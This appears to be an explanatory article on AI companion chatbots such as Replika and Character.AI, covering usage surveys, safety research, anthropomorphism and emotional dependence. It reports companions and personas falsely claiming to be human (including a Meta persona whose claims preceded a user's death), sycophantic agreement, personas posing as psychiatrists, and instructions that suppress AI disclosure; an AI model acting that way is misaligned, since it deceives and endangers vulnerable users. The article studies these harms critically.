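# AI companions: the risks of imitating human relationships and of unsafe conversation

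## What AI companions are

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for a continuing social or emotional relationship. Its users treat it as a friend, a romantic partner or a confidant, and some return to the same character for months or years. Replika and Character.AI are the two best-documented services. Some users credit companions with easing their loneliness or keeping them alive. Parents, regulators and researchers blame companions for emotional dependence, sexual conversation with children and dangerous replies to people in crisis. Some of these complaints have gone to court.

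Most definitions of AI companions are based on what the maker intended. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li et al., 2026) describes companions as systems designed for sustained social and emotional interaction, unlike chatbots that only answer questions or help with single tasks. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik et al., 2024) likewise classes Replika and Character.AI as companionship-oriented, Woebot as a therapy agent and ChatGPT as general-purpose. Companions have no set end point, unlike therapy apps and video game characters. A therapy app works toward a treatment goal, and a patient who gets better can stop using it. A video game character has a part in a plot or contest, and the player's acquaintance with it normally ends with the game.

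The line between AI companions and games is unclear in practice. Character.AI also hosts text adventures, and some people write fiction with a persona (the character a companion plays) without confiding in it. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 155 chat histories donated by Replika and Character.AI users and set aside 41 as pure role-play, in which the user and chatbot only act out a story.

Defining AI companions by what they were designed for misses much of their use. People also confide in general assistants, so the same program can be a companion to one person and a spreadsheet helper to another. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who use chatbots for social, emotional or entertainment purposes. In the previous six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. Only 1% named Character.AI as the chatbot they used most.

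### Replika and Character.AI

Replika is an AI companion app that the company Luka released in November 2017. Eugenia Kuyda, a Russian-born journalist, co-founded Luka, whose main product was at first a chatbot that recommended restaurants. Kuyda says that after a friend died in 2015, she turned the friend's text messages into a chatbot, which helped her remember their conversations. Replika grew out of that experiment. Luka supplies the basic character, and each user shapes a private copy of it. The free version offers a "friend", while subscribers can make the companion a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. 60% of paying users have described their relationship with it as romantic. Kuyda put the number of users above 30 million in August 2024, and the total passed 40 million in 2025. These figures appear to count everyone who ever signed up, so they don't show how many people talk to a Replika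 in a given week.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, who had worked on the conversational model LaMDA at Google, founded Character.AI in November 2021 and opened the site to the public in September 2022. Users create the personas by describing a character from its own point of view, writing a greeting and adding sample conversations. Many personas imitate celebrities or fictional heroes. Users can publish a persona for anyone to chat with before anyone at the company has read it. In October 2024, for example, Character.AI took down a persona modelled on a murder victim after her father alerted the company.

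Investors funded much of Character.AI's early growth, with a $150 million round in March 2023 that valued the company at about $1 billion. In May 2023 it began selling a $9.99 monthly subscription that gave users faster replies and let them skip the waiting room. In January 2024 the site had 3.5 million visitors a day, the vast majority aged 16 to 30. The income did not cover the costs, and the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

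### How a companion produces a reply

Current companions run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, describe how developers built the chatbots of that time. They trained a network on freely available conversation, for example from Twitter, Reddit and film subtitles, and then trained it further on smaller, curated sets that taught particular conversational skills. ("E2E" means end-to-end: one network turns the message into the reply, with no hand-built analysis of meaning in between.) Today's models learn from far more text but typically still write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes

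p(next token | persona instructions, stored memories, conversation so far)

which is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

The company's software assembles all the text to the right of the bar before the model runs. The persona instructions usually come first. For example, the model might be instructed to play Mara, a teasing 27-year-old marine biologist who never breaks character. With different instructions, the same model can play a pirate or a psychiatrist.

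The model itself keeps nothing from one message to the next, so the software sends it the recent conversation again each time. Because older messages eventually no longer fit, the software also stores some facts outside the model and retrieves those that seem relevant. If a user mentioned in March that her sister was ill, the software may add a note of this to the text it sends in May, and the companion asks after the sister. To the user this looks like attentiveness. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this continuity, which older, scripted chatbots lacked, to conversation histories and external memory.

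Developers also tune the model on human ratings, mostly before release. People score or compare sample replies, and further training makes replies like the favoured ones more probable. Character.AI users also rate replies from one to four stars, which mainly affects the character being rated but has some effect on the whole system. Because people tend to like hearing that they are right, their ratings train the model towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. In the Rainie and Husser survey, as summarised by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 35% of respondents said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. The true share may well be higher, since people find it hard to see agreement with themselves as a fault. A company can also tune a model for longer conversations, which causes other problems.

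Finally, many services add a safety filter. A second program, called a classifier, scores the user's message, the draft reply or both for content such as violence or sex. If the score is too high, the user gets a canned reply. Dinan and colleagues describe this method and a cruder one that blocks listed words and phrases. In December 2024, Character.AI introduced filters on both messages and replies for users under 18. Filters work best on openly offensive text, but much of what can go wrong with a companion doesn't involve such text.

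### How many people use them

About one American adult in twenty-five uses a chatbot for companionship, and one in ten uses one for emotional support or advice, according to a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five gets emotional support from a chatbot (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Only 3% of all adults use Character.AI.

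Three months later, Rainie and Husser reported a figure almost seven times as large: 27% of adult internet users counted as "AI companion users". Nearly all of the gap comes from their definition, which included anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, ranging from romantic chat to amusing oneself. Amusement was by far the most common, at 66% of those who qualified. On comparable questions, the two surveys agree fairly well. Of those who qualified, 20% had sought companionship when lonely, or about 5% of online adults, close to Pew's 4%, and 32% had discussed their feelings, or about 9% of online adults, compared with Pew's 10% for emotional support.

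Even within one survey, the share of people who describe AI as a friend can depend on how the question is worded. When Rainie and Husser asked respondents to choose a description of their relationship with AI, 17% picked "somewhat like a friend or confidante" and 45% said it was just a tool. When the same people were asked directly whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes.

The figures for teenagers are harder to reconcile. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. A few months earlier, Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's use of technology, had reported in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions and 52% did so at least a few times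 a month. It told respondents that AI companions included Character.AI and Replika, and that ChatGPT or Claude could also count if used "as companions", so a teenager who had tried a persona once for fun could reasonably answer yes.

That breadth cannot be the whole explanation, because only 64% of teenagers in McClain and colleagues' survey used chatbots for anything at all. The two samples must also differ in some other way. McClain and colleagues reached teenagers through their parents, which may have made some teenagers less forthcoming. The 72% is best read as the share who have tried something companion-like, and is a poor estimate of how many have a relationship with a chatbot.

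More recent data point to a figure in between. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 37% of 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI have discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly a third of all children that age. This figure includes children who did this only once, and discussing a problem is a broader category than getting emotional support.

Estimates of romantic use are the least certain. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports a survey by the Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, which found that 15% of Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married regularly chatted with a romantic AI companion. Rainie and Husser's figures imply closer to 4% of adults under 30, even though they counted anyone who had done so in the past six months. Regular use should be less common than any use in that period, so the 15% figure needs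 confirmation.

### Safe and unsafe conversation

A conversation with a chatbot is safe if the replies do not harm the user or anyone else, immediately or over time. Dinan and colleagues used roughly this definition in 2021, but acknowledged that what counts as "safe" language varies between cultures and people. They named three ways a chatbot can fail rather than proposing a general theory.

In the first, which they called the instigator effect, the system starts the harm itself. Their main example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 because it produced offensive messages. A companion would show the same effect if a user typed that she was bored this evening and it answered that she would have more friends if she ate less.

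The yea-sayer effect occurs when a system goes along with something harmful the user has said. Suppose a user writes that his flatmates are plotting against him and that he means to get them first. The companion shows the effect if it replies, "I'm on your side, do what you have to." Dinan and colleagues traced this failure to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that echoed users' own words back to them. Sycophancy makes it more likely in a modern system.

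The impostor effect occurs when the system gives unsafe advice on a matter that calls for an expert. For example, a user might ask whether she can drink with her new sleeping tablets, and a companion in the role of a doctor might tell her that two glasses of wine are fine. Dinan and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which a participant told Siri, Apple's voice assistant, that he was taking the opioid OxyContin and asked how many drinks he could have that night. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and he concluded that he could drink until ten.

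Cleaner training data and filters can do a lot to reduce the instigator effect. They do less about the other two effects, because a reply such as "I agree with you" can look harmless without the message before it. In 2021 Dinan and colleagues attributed the problem largely to systems' poor understanding of the conversation. That explanation applies less now that language models are far better at following context. But tuning on ratings still rewards agreement, and persona instructions can still make a model pose as an expert. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over personas that allegedly claimed to be licensed psychiatrists.

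Dinan and other researchers turned the scheme into a testing toolkit, SafetyKit, in 2022, and the *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) credits it with inspiring further work. Such tests can expose particular errors but cannot prove that none remain. They also assess a reply in its immediate context, whereas a companion may talk to the same person for a year. Nguyen and colleagues argue that most current safety testing has this limitation. They point out that one supportive reply may be entirely appropriate, while hundreds that encourage a user to withdraw from other people can do damage. They use "relational harm" to mean bad consequences that arise within or through the relationship with the companion. This harm can occur even if no single message would fail a test.

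Harm from the relationship can also make a bad reply more dangerous. For example, a widower might talk to the same companion every evening for a year and stop returning his daughter's calls. If he then writes that his heart tablets make him tired and that he may stop taking them, the companion might answer that he knows his own body best. A new user might mention that answer to someone and hear that it was wrong, but the widower has nobody to mention it to and has come to trust the companion more than his doctor.

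## When a companion seems to be a person

The common complaint that AI companions blur the line between people and machines conflates four states of mind. Suppose a companion sends the message "I missed you today" to four users. Ana believes that a man typed it (mistaken identity). Ben knows that software wrote it but believes that the software was lonely (belief in machine feelings). Carla believes neither, but the message still cheers her up (knowing attachment). Dev is writing a story with the persona and treats the message as its next line (playing along).

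A safeguard that helps one of these users may not help another. Telling Ana that she is talking to a machine corrects her mistake, but Ben and Carla already know this, and Dev would find the reminder an interruption.

Companion users seem to rarely mistake an AI for a person. *RealityTest* (2026), a study by British government researchers and others, includes a survey of 503 British adults, 63% of whom had at some time been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI. The researchers added accounts from Reddit, for a total of 356 reports of such doubt, of which 277 involved customer service and only 7 involved companions or AI therapy. This method would miss anyone who never had doubts, so the true number of people in Ana's position may be higher.

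It is harder to say how many users are in Ben's position. In the survey behind *Digital Companionship* (2025), Replika users gave their chatbot's mind an average rating of 5.74, compared with 3.81 from ChatGPT users. But Replika may attract people who tend to see minds in software. People can also credit a chatbot with a mind without thinking that it feels anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) separates agency, such as planning and self-control, from experience, such as pleasure and pain, and a chatbot that says "I missed you" is claiming to have experience.

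### The ELIZA effect

People attributed minds to chatbots long before language models existed. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to see more understanding, empathy or intelligence in a program than its workings justify. It is named after the program that Weizenbaum (1966) described in *ELIZA*, in enough detail to show how little the program did.

ELIZA scanned each sentence for a keyword, cut the sentence up according to a pattern attached to that word, and put some of the pieces into a stock phrase. One pattern was (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stood for any number of words. It split "It seems that you hate me" into four pieces: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), inserted the third piece to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If ELIZA found no keyword, it gave an empty remark or went back to something from earlier in the conversation.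 Weizenbaum compared the program to a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days", catches only the words "I am", and politely asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days.

Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker sustains the sense of being understood by making this assumption. He gave much the same explanation for the script in a later interview. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) warns that this explanation may be partly hindsight, since the title of the 1966 paper describes ELIZA as a program for studying communication and doesn't mention therapy.

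ELIZA's effect on its users came to alarm its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum. Public Citizen, an American consumer-rights group, quotes his later remark that brief contact with ELIZA could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". This was his observation, and the 1966 paper on ELIZA does not report how many users held any particular belief about the program. Users sat at a typewriter connected to a computer, and ELIZA worked best when they were told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. They therefore began by playing along, and some then came to feel understood.

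ELIZA's role as a therapist excused its ignorance of subjects such as boats, which modern companions can discuss. Freire and colleagues cite the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who see a real difference between the systems because the impression of talking to someone soon wears off with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that better conversation could equally strengthen the ELIZA effect, since fluent text is not by itself evidence that anything understands or cares.

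### Which cues have which effect

An anthropomorphic cue is a design feature that makes software seem human. Different cues affect users differently. A name or a friendly tone is unlikely to convince anyone that a human is typing. Claims about the world outside the chat, such as a street address, an offer to meet or a denial of being an AI, are more likely to mislead users in this way.

When a companion talks about its feelings and needs, it encourages users to believe that it has them. Interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) include a user whose companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. Another participant, who had told her companion she was afraid of still being single at college, said it had gone from seeming like a tool to seeming "like a person in my eyes". How the maker describes the product also matters. According to *Presenting Large Language Models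 as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people attribute different mental capacities to language models when the models are described as companions.

Cues can build closeness without any false belief. One such cue is self-disclosure, which means talking about oneself and one's feelings. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German students exchange answers with a stranger for 15 minutes. The strangers' answers were written in advance, some by real people and some by Google's PaLM 2 model, which had instructions to answer as fictional students. When the questions were personal and the students believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI characters (4.48 on the closeness scale) than to the real people (3.85).

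The AI characters also disclosed more about themselves, and students tended to feel closer to partners who disclosed more. That link was weak, and there were only six partners of each kind, so something else in the answers may have contributed. The result is still striking because PaLM 2 had no life to disclose and made up every treasured memory it described.

Other cues, such as a persona that narrates its own gestures or has the name of a dead writer, signal fiction from the start and invite users to play along. In practice the states overlap, and users may drift from one to another. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a tension between knowing that a chatbot is a program and attributing intentions to it anyway. *RealityTest* notes that people who start out fully aware of what a companion is may later lose some of that awareness.

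### The argument that companions deceive

The charge that companions deceive their users rests on four premises:

1. Companions present themselves as having feelings and as being in a relationship with the user.
2. Nobody has grounds to assert that these feelings, or a relationship in which both sides care, exist.
3. Users rely on the presentation, for example when they confide in a companion, stay with it or pay for it.
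4. It is wrong to profit from people's reliance on a claim that one has no grounds to make.

If all four are true, companies that sell companions are wronging their users. The argument does not require the software to intend anything, since people chose the design and collect the money.

One objection to the claim about presentation is that a companion's words are fiction. An actor who says "I love you" on stage is not lying to the audience. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues similarly suggest that we can see chatbots in general as actors, each playing a single character, according to Imperial College London's *Altering our language can help us deal with the intelligence of chatbots*.

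A theatre audience can tell where the play ends, but when a companion's user talks about a real divorce and the persona responds with invented sympathy, nothing marks the boundary between fact and fiction. Companies also make claims outside the fiction. For example, Replika's website has advertised "The AI companion who cares". The objection that a companion's persona is only fiction therefore works for a pirate adventure, but not for a product that its maker sells as caring.

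Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether software could feel anything, so a companion might really miss its user. This uncertainty supports the second premise rather than refuting it, because nobody has grounds to assert an answer to an open question. A companion's own words are also poor evidence of feelings, since they depend on its persona instructions. Because the question is open, it would be more accurate for companions to say that there is no good evidence they have feelings than to flatly deny having them.

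Those who object to the premise about reliance point out that the comfort is real, whatever produces it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) discusses a study of Replika users by Guingrich and Graziano. Users who saw the chatbot as more conscious and humanlike also viewed it more favourably and reported better moods, self-esteem and relationships with family and friends. These are correlations between self-reports, so they can't show that the belief caused the benefit. If it did, these users would be relying on the presentation in the way the argument describes.

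Believing that a companion is conscious can also do harm. The same paper mentions users who lost the motivation to socialise once a companion met their social needs, and the risk that an endlessly patient companion leads people to expect the same patience from other humans. But it also says that users may not always need this belief to benefit, and Carla doesn't. The premise about reliance is therefore true of only some users.

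A companion company may well earn more if a user believes that her companion will be lonely when she cancels. Novelists and film studios also make money from the feelings they arouse, which isn't usually considered fraud, but a studio earns nothing extra if someone in the audience believes that the heroine is real. The wrong is worse when a companion's user is less able to notice the mistake. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023) lists young people, older people and people with mental illness as most at risk of manipulation by humanlike chatbots.

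The argument is sound against a company that encourages and profits from a false or groundless belief, but it doesn't show that every companion deceives every user.

### Three cases

In *The Ticker Tape*, the law scholar Andelka Phillips reports asking several companions in November 2026 whether they were human. On Character.AI, a time-travelling persona said yes, and an Oscar Wilde persona answered, "I am quite human, I assure you." One persona on Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood", while another admitted that it was not quite human. Pi, a chatbot without a fictional character, said that it was an AI. A persona on Nomi said that it was definitely human, but when Phillips asked whether anyone on Nomi was an AI, it replied that it could not say whether it was one itself.

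Few people will conclude from the Wilde persona's answer that Oscar Wilde is alive. But a user may ask the same question because they sincerely want to know. A good rule would let a persona stay in character while the user is plainly playing, and make it drop the character when the question seems serious. The answer "Fully flesh and blood" is much harder to justify, because nothing in it suggests fiction. The Nomi persona's replies are more likely to leave a user thinking the software has feelings. Phillips's examples show that such answers occur, but there are too few of them to show how often.

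These answers depend partly on how companies and users write personas. *RealityTest* took the six models that had been most honest about being an AI and varied their instructions. Without a role, 75% to 91% of their replies to direct questions disclosed that the model was an AI. With a role, such as customer service agent or companion, the range fell to 52% to 78%. Adding "Always stay in character" lowered it further, and "Never say you are AI" lowered it to between 3% and 27%. That last instruction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's rate from nearly 90% to under 5%. A company that controls the instructions can therefore do a lot to reduce false answers.

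The second case is a user who knows that the companion is an AI. One participant in Nguyen and colleagues' study, who felt that there was no one else to turn to, reflected, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI". The deception argument does not apply here, because this sadness comes from a true belief. The user need not secretly believe that the companion cares, just as people can cry at films without believing in the characters. If the company has done something wrong in this case, perhaps it is encouraging emotional dependence.

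The deception argument is strongest in the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey. Jeff Horwitz investigated his death for Reuters in 2025, and the full report appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Wongbandue had never fully recovered mentally from a stroke in 2017, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion. He began exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a persona Meta itself had created. It soon turned the conversation romantic and proposed a meeting.

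He repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. The persona replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and later gave him a New York address and a door code. On 25 March 2025 he hurried out in the dark to catch a train, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

Meta had disclosed that Billie was an AI. A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but the persona's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the persona's name, but a blue tick, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared next to its picture. The man was confused, and the persona's direct answer to his question contradicted the disclosures.

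The fiction defence fails here, because Wongbandue never asked for romantic role-play and acted on what the persona told him. His daughter thinks he would probably not have believed a woman was waiting for him in New York if the persona had not claimed to be real. She may be right, but he also ignored his family's pleas that day, so an honest answer might not have stopped him. Horwitz found nothing in Meta's internal rules to stop its chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Meta's personas were still doing both in conversations with Horwitz. Meta declined to comment on the death.

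### Setting boundaries

One proposed safeguard is boundary-setting, in which the chatbot states its limits or points the user to other people. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built a benchmark (a standard test) to measure how often models do this. From 698 posts containing the word "companion" on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, they picked out 53 detailed personal accounts. They used these to list user behaviours, such as naming the chatbot, confessing loneliness or declaring love. Three language models then wrote 368 test messages covering 31 of the behaviours.

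Kaffee and colleagues sent each message once to four models: Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4 Sonnet. A fifth model, Qwen-3, judged the replies. It rated each one low, medium or high for four behaviours that reinforce companionship:

- agreeing too readily
- talking as if it were human
- trying to keep the user in the conversation
- presenting itself as better than human company

It also rated four that maintain boundaries:

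- sending the user to other people
- admitting that it cannot replace a professional
- explaining its limits as a program
- declining to take on a human role

All four models reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. The gap was widest for Gemma-3 and narrowest for Phi-4. For example, when a user expressed romantic feelings, Phi-4 replied that it was not a person and had no feelings or consciousness, while Gemma-3 responded favorably to the suggestion that it should have a name. Among the types of reply that reinforced companionship, disparaging human company was the least common.

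Most worryingly, Kaffee and colleagues report that the models' boundaries weakened as users became more vulnerable. Claude-4 Sonnet was the most likely to resist a human role when users talked of love or friendship, yet it set as few boundaries as Gemma-3 when they revealed problems such as grief or depression. In those conversations, o3-mini did better on most of the boundary measures. All the models explained their technical limits when a user said the model was "growing", which suggests that they could set boundaries but did not do so consistently.

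These scores rate the replies and don't measure their effects on users. Kaffee and colleagues criticise, for example, the reply "It's completely okay to not be okay right now" to a user with anxiety and depression. A friend might say the same, and it could do some good. The test also used general-purpose models that are now old and had no persona, and it sent them one message at a time. A companion instructed to play a devoted girlfriend would probably set fewer boundaries.

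*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) addresses one weakness of the earlier work, its reliance on a single judge and a single reply to each message. It applies the INTIMA measures to replies to users who disclose something personal, and uses three AI judges. The judges gave three different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases. This suggests the measures are fairly repeatable, but AI judges can share the same bias, and their agreement doesn't show that a reply was good for the user.

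Boundaries seem most useful when they are specific. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, recommends that a companion never imply that it has needs the user must satisfy, and never express jealousy or distress when the user leaves. A companion can follow this advice and still be warm. Doing so would help users like Ben, who may feel guilty about neglecting a machine that seems lonely, without lecturing Carla.

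### Telling users that it is a machine

The simplest safeguard is to tell users that the companion is a machine. New York and California go further and require regular reminders. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that such reminders may fail or do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains their argument.

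They think reminders may fail because most people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. Reminders might even strengthen the attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, reports that they also worry that users might reveal intimate matters without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

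They also fear that a lonely person who feels supported by a companion may feel lonelier when reminded that it isn't human. In the worst case, they argue, a reminder that the companion is out of reach in this world could encourage a user to consider suicide. They point to a young person whose final message before suicide expressed a wish to join the chatbot. That case shows that such a wish can arise, but not that a reminder would cause it.

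Some experimental evidence supports the claim that reminders do little. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. One group saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and another saw no label. Opinions moved by 13.1 points out of 100 with the label and 12.6 without it, and the label made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. The label probably had little effect because at least 98% of people in every group, including the unlabelled one, knew they had been talking to an AI.

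In the second part of their experiment, Kleinert and colleagues found that a label did affect closeness. Students who believed that their partner was an AI rated their closeness at 3.72 on average, compared with 4.17 for those who believed that it was human. Closeness still grew during the conversation in both groups. The two experiments are compatible, because Kleinert and colleagues changed what students believed by labelling the partner as an AI for some and falsely as human for others, whereas a reminder only repeats what someone already knows.

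Kleinert and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on the idea that reminders make people confide more. Students who thought they were talking to an AI disclosed about as much as the others and wrote slightly shorter answers. However, these were healthy students in a single short conversation with a stranger, and long-term users of a companion might react differently.

Disclosure works best when people learn something new from it. A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, which included an order to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. A companion company could likewise tell users if it had tuned a persona to prolong conversations. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of disclosure on companions, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that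 the effect may fade as people get used to the notice.

Someone like Wongbandue most needs an honest answer at the moment of doubt. When people asked directly, the text models in *RealityTest* disclosed that they were AI at rates from 8% to 92%, and the wording of the question affected the result more than the choice of model. Participants wrote or spoke 3,152 messages to find out what they were talking to, but only 31% of these asked directly. Others asked, for example, whether the chatbot was married or could make a video call. If a companion discloses that it is an AI only when asked directly, many people who are trying to find out won't be told.

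There is thus a good case for a clear notice at the start and a truthful answer to any serious question, direct or not. The case for repeating the notice every few hours is much weaker, although the harm that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear is also unproven. Both want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording is best, according to Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works. A company could test the effect of reminders by giving them to a random half of its adult users for some months, then comparing how lonely the two groups feel and how much time they spend with other people.

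## Emotional dependence and loneliness

A user can spend hours with a companion, or love it, without depending on it. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish emotional reliance, emotional overreliance and relational harm, which people often confuse. Emotional reliance is the extent to which someone turns to an AI for comfort or to manage their feelings. It becomes overreliance when it grows compulsive, exclusive or ever more intense, or when it weakens the person's own judgement. Overreliance may or may not lead to relational harm.

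A night porter who chats with a companion for two hours every shift because he is bored uses it often but doesn't rely on it emotionally. A teacher who loves her companion but takes her worries to her sister is attached to it without being overreliant. A man who talks to his companion for only ten minutes a day may still be overreliant if he can't decide anything about his marriage without its approval.

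Overreliance on AI for factual advice has a fairly clear test, which is whether the user accepted a wrong answer. There is no such test for overreliance on AI for comfort, and nobody can say how many hours of it are too many. Nguyen and colleagues therefore look for particular kinds of behaviour instead of setting a limit on the amount. They count a bad outcome as relational harm only if the conversation links it to the companion, so a user's grief doesn't count if she merely tells the companion about a bereavement.

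### Signs of overreliance in real conversations

Nguyen and colleagues used earlier research to list 14 behaviours related to overreliance and, separately, 35 harms. They then looked for both in chats donated by Replika and Character.AI users. After they removed pure role-play, 114 conversations from 110 adults remained. Three to five people read each conversation message by message, and the team kept the labels that a majority accepted.

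At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), and observable harm appeared in 12 (10.5%). The behaviours appeared in only 9.8% of users' messages, and five conversations accounted for about three-fifths of those messages.

Most of the behaviours behind the 63.2% figure are mild. The most common, found in 58 of the 72 conversations, was treating the AI as a genuine companion. One user received this label for asking a persona about its "life as a spy" and offering to listen to its experiences. Sharing private details came next, in 35 conversations. By Nguyen and colleagues' own definition, neither behaviour amounts to overreliance.

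The behaviours closest to the definition were much rarer. In five conversations, users described the AI as uniquely understanding or irreplaceable, and in five they said they needed other people less. Only one user reported going back to the companion after trying to stop. More often, users sought comfort from the AI (16 conversations) or let it settle emotional questions for them (13). The study is therefore stronger evidence that intimacy with companions is common than that overreliance is common.

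It could also have missed overreliance, because a transcript rarely shows lost sleep or an unreturned phone call. Compulsive use would also be hard to see in many of the chat histories because they were short. Among the 63 people whose chats had usable dates, half had histories that spanned no more than a few hours.

Most of the harms were bad feelings. When one man told his Replika he had just discovered that his wife of 20 years was cheating on him, it asked for his name. He replied that it wasn't listening and that he was heartbroken. Being asked this could hurt even someone who didn't depend on the companion. Another user credited her companion with keeping her alive, but also felt "really guilty" for not making more time for it.

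Nguyen and colleagues found that overreliance behaviours and harms often appeared together. This is partly because they listed emotional dependence as a behaviour and dependency as a harm. The study also could not show that the behaviours caused the harms.

### What to do about the signs

If a company had raised an alarm whenever a conversation contained any of the 14 behaviours, it would have raised 72 alarms in this sample. Even if those included all 12 conversations with observed harm, the other 60 alarms (83%) would have interrupted users who showed no sign of harm. Some of those users may have suffered harm that they never mentioned or that came later, but the company couldn't have identified them from the alarms.

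Automatic detection would add its own mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues tested three open models, which they could run on their own computers without sending intimate chats to another company. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up reached an F1 score of 0.70 and passed a test of overall accuracy. (F1 combines the share of flagged messages that contain the behaviour with the share of real cases that the model catches.) The models never detected the two rarest behaviours, compulsive return and reduced need for other people, which are also among the most worrying.

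The tests were easier than real use would be, because one in every five messages contained the behaviour. In the full set of 12,726 user messages, only 16 described the AI as uniquely understanding or irreplaceable. In a test with 16 real cases and 64 other messages, a detector that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of other messages would flag about 14 correctly and at most one or two by mistake. In the full set, it would still flag about 14 correctly, but also about 127 by mistake. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how precise their detectors would be at realistic rates.

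They propose graduated interventions, which respond to repeated patterns and start with small interruptions:

- If a user keeps letting the companion settle emotional questions, it could ask for the user's own view first or offer several possibilities.
- If it seems to be replacing other people, it could encourage the user to consider other sources of support.
- If the relationship keeps causing distress, it could remind the user that a companion's memory or personality may change.

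More intrusive steps should require stronger evidence. In their view, automatic detection alone should never justify a drastic step. This seems right, since a needless question takes the user a few seconds to answer, while losing access to a companion could hurt them a good deal. The reminder also differs from the notices that New York and California require, because it may contain something users had not considered.

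Nobody has tested whether these interventions work, and even a well-meant suggestion can go wrong. In one of the donated chats, a companion encouraged a user to see a therapist, and the user replied that she couldn't afford one and was starting to hate herself. A companion should probably ask what help the user can get before recommending any.

Monitoring also creates a privacy problem, because a company can spot a pattern only by analysing months of intimate conversation. It could use the same records to find out what keeps a lonely user talking. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to collect as little data as possible and to give users control over it.

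### How dependence may form

An AI companion is available at any hour, never gets tired and has no troubles of its own unless its instructions include them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, suggest that people who get used to this may come to find human relationships hard work by comparison. This is plausible, but their study didn't test it.

People can come to use a chatbot as a companion without having set out to. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, found that only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". In the 2026 study, people who used Character.AI more intensively at the start were using it more for companionship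 a year later.

Self-disclosure could feed dependence in a loop, in which a user confides in the companion, feels closer to it and so confides more. The 2026 study only partly supports this. Intensive users went on to disclose more, but people who disclosed more at the start did not go on to use the chatbot more intensively. Confiding may be more a result of heavy use than a cause of it.

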